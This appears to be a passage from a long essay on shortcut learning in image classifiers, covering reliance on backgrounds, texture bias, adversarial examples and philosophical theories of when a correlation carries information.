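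Sometimes the cue comes from ordinary software. Factories use anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it examined relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues traced one such case to the program that shrank the photographs. Their detector compared each new picture pixel by pixel with pictures of faultless products, and partly relied on fine detail that a crude shrinking method had left in. When they switched to a better method, which smooths this detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the products and their defects were the same.

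## Backgrounds and other surroundings of the object

Cows graze and seabirds fish, so grass accompanies cows and water accompanies seabirds in the world as well as in a data set. A copyright tag has no such connection to horses. A network that relies on grass or water will therefore be right in more places than one that relies on a tag, which also makes the fault easier to miss.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of a commercial image-tagging service that labelled cows in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "no person" but no animal. For another, the closest label was "mammal".

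### New camera sites

To measure the problem, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph any animal that sets off a heat or motion sensor. Each camera stays in one place, so the background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the view. The researchers used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures taken on even days at ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same sites and on pictures from nine new sites in the same region.

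| Share of animals misclassified | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Pictures cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping, which removes most of the background, halved the gap between familiar and new sites from about 22 points to 11. The error at new sites was still more than double the error at familiar ones, so background was probably not the only cause. Removing the background may not explain all of the improvement either, because cropping also makes a small animal larger in the image the network receives.

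The type of camera, the lighting and how often each species appears also change from site to site. If raccoons came mostly to one camera, the rocks in front of it would predict a raccoon, much as the hospital predicted pneumonia in the X-rays. Those rocks have no general connection with raccoons, so some backgrounds are more like the copyright tag than like pasture.

More pictures of the same places would not have solved the problem. Accuracy on cropped pictures of animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Finding an animal was much less of a problem than naming it. A separate program that only located animals scored about 77% at familiar sites and 71% at new ones, and the difference nearly vanished when it could use several frames taken a second apart.

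### Moving the object to another background

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds to isolate the background's effect. They used nine broad classes from ImageNet, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. In one set of test pictures, each object's new background came from another picture of the same class, so a fish was placed in the water from a different fish picture. In a second set, the backgrounds came from random classes.

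After training on the nine classes, ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 96.3% of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 89.9% with backgrounds from the same class and 75.6% with random ones. The first drop of 6.4 points is a rough measure of the harm done by cutting and pasting. The further drop of 14.3 points between the two edited sets is a better measure of reliance on the background, because the researchers had edited both sets in the same way. This second drop ranged from 6 to 22 points across the networks they tested. It was only 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, which has 1,000 narrower classes. Neither the narrower classes nor the larger number of pictures fully explained why the drop was smaller.

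When the researchers covered each object with strips of its background, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes still identified the object 43.6% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this success may have come from the size of the covered area, which could indicate how large the object had been. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on pictures without objects, apparently by using this cue.

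Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the network name the background's class instead. This shows that the dependence is widespread, but not how often it causes mistakes, since few users will meet the worst of thousands of backgrounds. They also concluded that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it includes every object that the network recognised in the original picture but not on a random background, and the editing or a misleading new background must have caused some of those failures.

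Training on random backgrounds removed most of the network's dependence on the background. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original pictures. When shown only a background, the network did barely better than guessing. So the objects contained enough information for the task, but ordinary training did little to make the network rely on them alone.

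Networks that did better on ImageNet were better at classifying images from the background alone, but also lost less accuracy when the background changed. A network can therefore get more information from the surroundings and still depend on them less.

### Waterbirds and the misleading average

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or forest to make a data set called Waterbirds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land, so a network could get all 56 wrong and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

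For this reason, the researchers tested each combination of bird and background separately. The table gives the average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and the accuracy in the worst group.

| How they trained ResNet-50 | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, until it fitted every training picture | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Usual method, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
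| Usual method, stopped after one pass through the pictures | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Training for the worst group, with the strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

The averages differ by less than four points, but the worst-group scores range from 6.7% to 84.6%. Guessing between the two kinds of bird would score 50%, so 6.7% is good evidence that the network was relying on the background. The first network correctly classified all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, which suggests that it had memorised many of them. Checking each group in the training set would therefore not have revealed the fault.

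The last row uses a different aim for training. The usual method reduces the average loss, a measure of the network's error, over all the pictures. Sagawa and colleagues instead reduced

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

When waterbirds on land are the worst group, those 56 pictures then matter more than the thousands of landbirds on land. With further tuning, the method reached 91.4% in the worst group and 93.5% on average. It requires someone to suspect the background in advance and sort the training pictures by it. (Retraining only the last layer of an ordinary network also works well on Waterbirds.)

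*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports accuracy in all four groups for a version of CLIP.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP classified both kinds of bird more accurately on their usual background. Its average accuracy is 87% if each combination of bird and background counts equally, and about 96% if the combinations are weighted by their size in the training set. The weighted average is higher mainly because nearly three quarters of the training pictures show landbirds on land.

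### How far newer models rely on backgrounds

This version of CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so it presumably learned its preference from the pictures and captions it was trained on, in which ducks are also mostly on water.

Some versions of CLIP do much better. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. On Xiao's random backgrounds, the same model scored 91.9%, compared with 76.3% for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so its error rate was about two thirds lower. Part of that improvement may reflect better recognition in general. Other versions remain weak. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports only 47.2% in the worst Waterbirds group for a CLIP model with a different design.

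Tests on unedited photographs also show large drops in accuracy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each on an easy and a hard background. One CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass, and 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% in trees. Across all the animals, CLIP models' accuracy was between 9 and 30 percentage points lower on the hard backgrounds. The drop was smaller for larger models and for models trained on carefully filtered data, but adding more training data did not reliably reduce it.

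These drops overstate the effect of backgrounds, because the researchers chose the easy and hard backgrounds based on where one CLIP model did best and worst. That choice also favours networks trained on ImageNet, which seemed to rely on backgrounds less than CLIP did. *From What to How* (2025) used other tests and found CLIP more resistant to spurious cues than simpler classifiers.

Rubinstein and colleagues cut the background out of both sets of photographs to check how much of the drop was due to it. The drop for ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained. The hard photographs were evidently harder in other ways too. For example, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter* that the flamingos differ in pose between the two sets.

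Agarwal and colleagues went further and attributed only 6.23% of CLIP's errors on the easy photographs, and 7.26% on the hard ones, to the background. They hid groups of image patches to find which regions supported the label CLIP chose, then checked whether those regions lay mostly on the animal. This probably underestimates the problem. If CLIP mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah, most of the support for "cheetah" will come from the animal, even if CLIP would have chosen correctly without the grass behind it. When the same researchers used an image-editing program to put objects in new settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with some classes losing almost nothing and others more than 50 points. But the program may also have altered the objects, so this figure is probably too high.

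In the most systematic recent measurement, *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including CLIP, on objects pasted onto 1,137 backgrounds. They used image classifiers to rank the pairings by how similar each object was to what the background had originally contained. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar pairings and the least, and the decline remained after they allowed for the object's size and position. Nature scenes caused most of the decline. Against some backgrounds, more often rooms and other human surroundings, unrelated objects were easier to recognise.

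Models that combine pictures with a large language model still have this problem. On Wang's photographs, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, which is built on CLIP, fell from 40.06% to 30.09%, a loss of about a quarter of its correct answers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on questions about 124 kinds of spurious correlation, not all of them involving backgrounds, and the best model answered 37.1% correctly. The questions came from mistakes that GPT-4o had made, so low scores were to be expected.

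Reliance on backgrounds has fallen a good deal in the best versions of CLIP, but changing the background still often lowers accuracy by around ten points. The leading multimodal models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these tests and may rely on backgrounds less.

### Why grass divides the theories more than the tag

Grazing explains why cows are usually on grass, and this explanation supports some counterfactuals. If a farmer had moved the herd yesterday, the cows would probably be on grass in another field today. But a network that responds to grass needs the reverse connection, from grass to cows, which grazing does much less to guarantee.

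Suppose 1% of the photographs in a large collection show a cow, 95% of those cows are on grass, and 20% of all the photographs show grass. The probability that a photograph with grass shows a cow is then 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75%. Grass makes a cow nearly five times as likely, but about 19 out of 20 photographs with grass contain no cow. Grass was a much better sign of a cow in the invented collection of cows and camels only because every photograph there showed one of the two animals.

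Unlike the grass, the tag may be a perfect match within the benchmark, but the match results only from a website's habit. Dretske's 1988 account can therefore cover the tag but not the grass, while Millikan's covers the grass but does not easily cover the tag.

Their disagreement over the tag matters little in practice, since everyone expects the tag to be useless on pictures from elsewhere. Naming the website settles most of the dispute. Grass has no such boundary. Any pasture can be empty, so choosing a smaller region does not make the correlation between grass and cattle perfect, and choosing a larger one need not destroy it as long as there are cattle. Which region to choose is a separate question, but no choice settles whether a weak connection with a good reason behind it is enough.

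On counterfactual theories, grass carries no information about a cow if the field would still be grassy without the cow. The answer may differ if we consider several decades, because many pastures exist only for cattle and would otherwise have become woodland or crops. But this connects grass with cattle farming, which does not help much in deciding whether a particular picture contains a cow.

Real ducks are often on water because they feed there, but the ducks in Waterbirds are on water because Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of them there. The researchers were imitating nature, but the data set would stay the same if every real duck moved to the woods tomorrow. By Shea's standard, the correlation therefore holds for different reasons in the two cases. A network that learned to associate ducks with water from Waterbirds and then succeeded with real ducks would be lucky in the same way as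 the person who avoided green-123 leaves.

### People use context too

A natural defence of these networks is that people also recognise things partly by their surroundings. Joubert and colleagues tested this in *Early interference of context congruence on object processing in rapid visual categorization of natural scenes* (2008). They flashed photographs and asked people to respond as fast as possible whenever they saw an animal. Some of the animals were in natural scenes, and the researchers had pasted others into city scenes. People missed more of the animals in the city scenes and took slightly longer to respond to the ones they noticed.

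A drop in accuracy on an unusual background does not show that a network has failed to learn what an animal looks like. Using the background can also be good reasoning. Suppose an animal's blurred outline favours a camel by 9 to 1, but the animal is standing on grass, which is 19 times as common behind cows as behind camels. If the two animals are otherwise equally likely and the two clues are independent for each animal, a cow is still the better guess, by about 2 to 1. Xiao and colleagues also accept that a background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted.

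The defence is much weaker when the object is clear. If the outline favours a camel by 1,000 to 1, a camel is still more than 50 times as likely as a cow on the same grass. Someone with time to look at a cow on a beach will call it a cow. Most objects in ImageNet are easy for people to recognise. Xiao and colleagues concluded that their networks relied on backgrounds more than people do, although they did not test people. Joubert's experiment does not contradict this, because participants had to respond quickly to a briefly flashed image and only had to detect an animal, not name its species.

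People can also choose better context. When a camera-trap picture is too dark or blurred to identify the animal, biologists often look at a clearer frame from the same sequence and follow the animal's movement between the two. This is better evidence than the vegetation, which only indicates which animals tend to live there, because the clearer frame shows that particular animal. Neighbouring frames also helped the network. When Beery and colleagues used its most confident answer from each sequence, its error on whole pictures at new sites fell from 41.04% to 34.53%.

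## Texture and predictive patterns people do not see

A copyright tag, a hospital's scanner and a patch of grass are all separate from the object a network is supposed to recognise, but a network can also rely on a property of the object itself that people hardly use. For example, it might recognise elephants by their wrinkled skin, which changing the background cannot separate from the elephant. If people recognise elephants by their outline instead, the skin might be called a shortcut, but this does not imply that its connection with elephants is accidental.

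### Cats with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects from 16 classes, such as cat, car and elephant, and 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of elephant skin. For man-made things, the "texture" was often many copies of the object packed together, such as rows of bottles. They then used a technique called style transfer to redraw the objects with these textures, which gave 1,280 pictures. Four networks trained on ImageNet had correctly classified all the original object and texture pictures, so any of them that failed to recognise a cat redrawn with elephant skin had recognised the same cat in the original picture.

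Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that no answer was right or wrong. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. For one picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top three labels were Indian elephant, indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan. Another ten people, asked to ignore the shape and name the texture, still often named the shape.

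To test whether training could change this preference, the researchers applied the style of a randomly chosen painting to each ImageNet photograph, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more robust to noise and nearly every other distortion tested, but not to blurring.

Texture was a very useful cue in the original photographs. The researchers tested a network that examines squares of only 9 by 9 pixels and adds up the results, so it cannot use the outline of anything large. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its top five guesses included the correct label 70.0% of the time. When they trained and tested it on the stylised pictures instead, the figure was 10.0%.

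### Why networks came to prefer texture

These networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters all over a picture, and this design might favour texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by training some networks to name the shape and others the texture in pictures where the two conflicted. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture, even with large letters made of small copies of a different letter. So the design did not prevent them from using shape.

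The usual way of preparing training pictures mattered more. To add variety, developers cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarge it. A piece of an elephant's flank shows the skin but not the outline. When Hermann and colleagues cut from the centre instead, ResNet-50's share of shape choices rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series of changes, they distorted the colours, added blur and noise, kept at least 64% of each picture, and trained for longer, which brought the share to 62.2%. These changes also raised accuracy on sketches from 22.4% to 30.5%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%.

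The elephants, their labels, and the connection between elephants and their skin all stayed the same, but the network learned to use a different cue. A network's preference for texture is therefore poor evidence about whether texture is a good sign of anything.

### What a forced choice leaves out

The percentages above omit every answer that matched neither cue. Hermann and colleagues report that their ordinary ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of the pictures, the texture in 48.4%, and neither in 39.9%. Its "shape preference" of 19.5% is thus calculated from only about 60% of its answers.

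A network may follow one cue when two conflict, yet classify just as accurately without it. Suppose a network adds up points for each label. Elephant skin adds three points to "elephant", an elephant's outline adds two, and a cat's outline adds two to "cat". Given a cat with elephant skin, the network will always answer "elephant", so its preference for texture is 100%. But if someone smooths away the skin texture in a photograph of an elephant, the outline still gives "elephant" two points and no other label gets any, so the answer is still correct.

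An image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant also has no correct label, because no such animal exists. The experiment can show how much people and networks differ, but concluding that the networks are making a mistake would require some independent reason to think that shape is a better sign than texture.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three further objections to the original experiment. The transferred textures included colours and bits of outline. They also covered the background, so texture took up more of the picture than shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

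Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 classes. They cut each picture into squares and shuffled them, using 9 squares to disrupt the overall shape and 36 to disrupt local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened the texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and removed the colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test and chose from a list of names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

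| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the 36 squares than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape and had no inherent bias towards texture.

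By the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling may therefore have caused the larger loss partly because it was the stronger treatment. The new figures also give some support to the original study's comparison of networks with people. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by only about a fiftieth.

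Some of the disagreement is about what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues counted rows of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, and a small piece of an elephant may contain both wrinkles and the edge of an ear. The results of both experiments are consistent with a network that depended heavily on small details, whether of texture or shape.

The later models in the table are much closer to people, and CLIP nearly matches them in every column. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a weaker texture bias in vision transformers, which compare all parts of a picture with one another, and more human-like use of shape in models trained on images and text. In their own test, though, the transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so training seems to matter at least as much as design. Modern training can include erasing parts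 of pictures, which resembles shuffling, and the researchers accept that this may have helped.

### Texture as a lawful sign

Even if the original reading was entirely right and a network recognised elephants only by their skin, the connection between the skin and the animal would not be accidental. An elephant's biology produces its skin, just as it produces its trunk and ears. If a cat had stood in front of the camera, the camera would have recorded fur. The same biology produces the skin in Kenya and in a Berlin zoo, so the correlation holds for a single reason, and the skin carries correlational information about elephants by Shea's standard.

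Wrinkled grey skin may not prove that an image shows an elephant, since a rhinoceros has it too, and an elephant's outline doesn't prove it either, since a bronze statue can have the same outline. A rule based on skin would correctly find no elephant in the statue, but it would also reject a pencil sketch, which most people would want the network to label "elephant". Which rule is better depends on whether the label is supposed to mean the animal or anything that depicts it.

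The cat with elephant skin shows what the network's activation depends on. It does not show that skin is a poor sign of elephants, because only an editing program can produce such a cat. Testing whether skin is a good sign requires looking at elephants and at the other things cameras are likely to photograph.

Texture is a less dependable sign of most man-made things, and 11 of the 16 classes in the experiment were man-made. A chair may be wood, steel or plastic, and a table may have the same grain as a wooden chair. A chair's shape is more closely tied to its being a chair, because people have to be able to sit on it. A network that recognised chairs by wood grain would depend on which materials furniture makers tend to use, much as the horse classifier depended on a website's practices. A single percentage for all 16 classes therefore combines cases where a preference for texture is well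 founded with cases where it is not.

In aerial and satellite images, texture can be closely related to what a label means. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on these images relied more on texture than did networks trained on ordinary photographs or medical images. They suggest this is because repeated patterns define many of the classes, such as fields and residential areas.

Texture does have a practical weakness. Rain, snow and electronic noise can hide fine detail while leaving the outline fairly clear. Geirhos and colleagues use this to explain the robustness of their shape-based network. The skin is still a good sign of an elephant, but the picture no longer shows it well, so the remedy might be either a better camera or a different network.

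### Patterns too faint to see

Networks respond to visible textures, such as an elephant's skin, and also to patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a well-known case in which researchers made tiny changes to the pixels of a picture of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but a network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such pictures, called *adversarial examples*, exposed quirks that a network had picked up from chance features of its training pictures.

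Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them come from real patterns in the data. Their definitions cover two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature *f* is any number that one can calculate from a picture *x*, scaled so that its average is zero. It is *useful* if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robustly* useful if this remains true when an opponent makes the worst possible small change δ to each picture:

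average of the lowest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) > 0.

A feature can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average one shade brighter than normal in pictures of cats and one shade darker in pictures of dogs, on a scale of 256 shades. Each pixel also varies independently by about 50 shades from picture to picture. Nobody could see the difference, but when a network adds up all the pixels, the variation largely cancels out and the total identifies the animal about 98% of the time. Yet if someone darkens every pixel in a picture of a cat by two shades, the total will usually indicate a dog. Real pixels don't vary independently, but the example shows how a pattern can be informative, invisible and fragile at once.

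To find out whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. For example, they took a picture of a dog, chose another class, such as cat, and altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network labelled the picture "cat". The picture still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "cat" in the new training set. They then trained a new network on such pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

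In one version, they chose the new labels at random, so the visible animal gave almost no clue to the label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as calling every dog a cat. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
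|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible animal perfectly predicted a training label that was always wrong. A network that had learned from the visible animals would have called every dog in the test a cat and scored close to zero. The random version is slightly weaker evidence. Ilyas and colleagues mention Gabriel Goh's finding that the alterations also strengthened visible features a little, enough to account for a small part of the accuracy.

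The same patterns would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures. Designs that learned more from these pictures tended to be fooled more often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks had picked up the same patterns.

Some adversarial examples do not rely on predictive patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed such examples, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. So a tiny change that fools a network does not by itself show that the network was using a predictive pattern.

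Even where there is a pattern, the experiment doesn't show what causes it. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so the result rules out chance, but the pattern could still be a side effect of how people gathered or processed the pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes faint patterns that are bound up with visible features from those that are artefacts of the data set. A pattern bound up with visible features might come from the fine structure of fur, and so be as lawful a sign as an elephant's skin, while an artefact might be no better than the copyright tag. Training a network on the altered pictures from one collection and testing it on photographs from another would help to tell the two apart.

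### Artefacts and colours only birds can see

Buckner argues that it is a mistake to divide such patterns into signal and noise, because they may also be *artefacts*, which help with prediction but are partly products of the equipment or method. His simplest example is lens flare, the bright shapes that a strong light produces in a photograph. The shapes indicate the light's position and strength, but they were not in the scene, and a different lens would have produced different ones.

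A stranger example comes from Buckner's time in Germany, when sunlight flickering through the trees on a cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine. This happened nowhere else in Germany, so the jagged shapes in his vision were a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day, though nobody would call them a feature of the forest.

Some real features are invisible to people. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and feathers that look dull to us may have strong contrasts for them. If a network responds to a pattern we can't see, it might be detecting something real, as the bird does, or something that isn't there, like a person seeing the patterns of a migraine aura. We can't tell which by looking.

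But an artefact can have a lawful cause. The flare would have been in a different place if the lamp had been on the left, so it carries information about the lamp. It misleads only someone who mistakes it for something else, such as a weapon's beam in a science-fiction film. The migraine also had a cause, which would have had the same effect on the next sunny day. Artefacts are risky because their connection with the target depends on a particular lens or brain. Similarly, if a faint pattern arises from the way one camera processes fur, it may be a lawful sign of fur in that camera's pictures but worthless in another's.

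Buckner also connects these patterns with an older puzzle about induction. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as applying to things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but we expect those examined later to be green. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution made people notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. This gives us some reason, as Buckner points out, to trust the groupings that seem natural to us, but no reason to think that the others will fail in new cases.

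To detect artefacts, Buckner recommends finding out which choices in building a network produce which kinds of pattern, and checking whether very different methods find the same one. He also proposes testing patterns by intervention, since changing a real cause should change its effects, whereas changing a migraine sufferer's medication will not change the forest. This test is too strict for judging whether something carries information. Pushing a barometer's needle up doesn't improve the weather, and painting an elephant doesn't change its species, yet the needle and the elephant's skin both carry information. Buckner allows that a weaker test might be enough in some sciences, such as whether a pattern holds across a variety of situations.

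### The horse that really can count

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) imagines a network that succeeds because it has found features that occur throughout a large body of data and help with prediction, but that no scientist recognises or has a concept for. Boge compares it to an "actually smart" version of Clever Hans, the horse that only seemed to understand arithmetic. This Hans would have found something real that his examiners did not understand.

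Boge's examples from physics show how a network can find such features. In one study, Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They suspected that it was working out the particle's mass from simpler measurements. They tested this by reweighting the simulated events so that the mass no longer distinguished those with the particle from those without. This reduced the network to guessing in one version of the simulation, but in another they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons flew apart.

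In a second study, Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum from its past positions. The network had three internal units for storing information. One unit came to track the strength of the damping and another tracked the spring constant, though the network was given neither quantity. The third unit was almost inactive.

These checks worked because physicists already knew about mass, damping and springs, so they knew what to remove or plot the activations against. Boge worries about cases in which nobody has that knowledge. He also argues that present networks would be poor at explaining their discoveries because they have only stand-ins for concepts, which function as concepts in some tasks but fail in others. This part of his argument has held up less well than the rest, because language models now explain their reasoning far better than those he discusses,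 though a fluent explanation may still be wrong about what the network used.

On an ordinary test set, the two kinds of Hans look the same because both give the right answers. Researchers can start to tell the two apart before they know the cue. Pfungst used blinders to show that Hans needed to see the questioner, though this test did not identify what Hans saw. Similarly, researchers can photograph the same animals with another camera, save the files in another format or collect new pictures in another country. If a network stays accurate across these changes, its success probably does not depend on the camera, the format or the original collection. Researchers would still not know what the pattern was, and Boge is right that scientists usually want to know.

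### Four complaints under one name

Calling a cue "spurious" makes it easy to confuse unfamiliar cues with accidental ones. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers and found that few define the word in causal terms. They identify four other reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, differs from what a person would use, or causes harm. Relevance and generalisation were common reasons, while 53 papers appealed to human-likeness and 80 to harm, and a paper could give more than one reason.

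Bell and Wang use texture as one example of the appeal to human-likeness. They cite the 2020 paper on shortcut learning in which Geirhos and colleagues argued that a rule based on texture alone fails to capture object recognition as people understand it. That is a fair complaint if the aim is to model human vision, but it does not show that texture is a poor predictor of whether an image contains an elephant. Bell and Wang also quote a survey by Ye and colleagues that lists texture with backgrounds and secondary objects as "non-essential features", so an elephant's skin falls in the same category as the grass it stands on.

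Human-likeness is a doubtful standard for other reasons too. Bell and Wang point out that most research on human perception has studied people in Western, educated and rich societies, and that some findings differ in other societies. Developers also often want a system to do better than people. A network that detected a cancer through a pattern no radiologist can see would fail this standard, but it would still be useful to patients if the pattern came from the disease.

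Generalisation comes closest to what Dretske and Shea require, but it is not the same. A lawful connection can fail to generalise when conditions change, as when snow hides an animal's skin. An unsupported inference can also succeed by luck, as with green-123 leaves. As Bell and Wang observe, no rule works on every possible set of data, so the complaint that a rule fails to generalise means little until someone says which new cases matter.

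Whether a correlation is harmful to use has even less to do with whether it is accidental. Many minority groups receive a great deal of online abuse, so mentions of these groups have a real and stable correlation with abusive language. A program that learns this correlation may flag harmless posts because they contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". Developers have good reason to stop the program from using the correlation because doing so harms the people who write those posts, and that reason would be just as good if the correlation were perfectly lawful.

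## Deciding over which circumstances the dependence must hold

Every signal works only under certain conditions. A fuel gauge fails if someone cuts its wires, but it still carries information about fuel when the wires are intact. This suggests a good defence of shortcuts. If we can assume intact wiring when we ask what information a gauge carries, perhaps we can also assume that cows stand on grass. A network that responds to grass would then carry information about cows in pictures like its training pictures, and its failure to recognise a cow on a beach would not show otherwise.

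### The spring and the pasture

Dretske considers a measuring instrument such as a voltmeter. The spring behind its pointer could weaken or break, the resistance of its leads could change, and a prankster or a god could interfere. If we counted all of these as possibilities, no reading would make any voltage certain, and the meter would carry no information, just as no pocket would ever be empty if dust and molecules counted as things. Dretske thinks this would make communication theory useless, because we can use it to measure how some things vary together only if other things stay fixed. The things held fixed are the channel conditions, and departures from them get a probability of 0.

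A defender of shortcuts can use the same reasoning. The probability that the voltage is what the meter shows is 1, given the reading and a sound spring. If a "cow" activation responds to grass, and only cows stand on grass, then the probability of a cow given that activation is also 1.

But this reasoning would turn any coincidence into information. If we take it as fixed that A dials B exactly when C dials D, then the ringing of D's telephone makes it certain that A is dialling B. So there must be a limit on what we may hold fixed. Dretske admits that the choice has "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element", but also requires the conditions to be stable and enduring. We also cannot ignore an alternative just because it is unlikely. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door, and Jimmy has a twin, Johnny, who rarely comes home this early. On Dretske's view, you lack the information that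 it is Jimmy as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility. A photograph of a cow on a beach is a similar case, since such photographs are unusual but do exist.

Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, adds that channel conditions are those that generate no information of their own. A sound spring meets this requirement because it stays the same between readings, but the ground doesn't, because it changes from picture to picture and a unit that detects grass responds to those changes. If the ground were always grass, the unit would always fire and would carry no information. The defender can therefore hold fixed only the match between ground and animal, which is what we wanted to know about.

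This doesn't rule out every such match. A barometer also relies on a match outside the instrument, between air pressure and storms, but physical laws keep that match in place. People can maintain one too, as when a farmer keeps cows on green matting in one pen and camels on sand in another, with a locked gate between them. A network that responds to green is about as dependable there as the voltmeter, and its developers can list the locked gate as a condition in the instructions. Nobody maintains the match between animal and background in photographs that the public takes. The voltmeter's spring is also easy to check by applying a known voltage, whereas a user of the network who never looks at the animals won't notice that the gate is open.

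Anyone may hold the training environment fixed, but the resulting claim covers only that environment and gives no reason to trust the network in others, such as on images taken on a beach.

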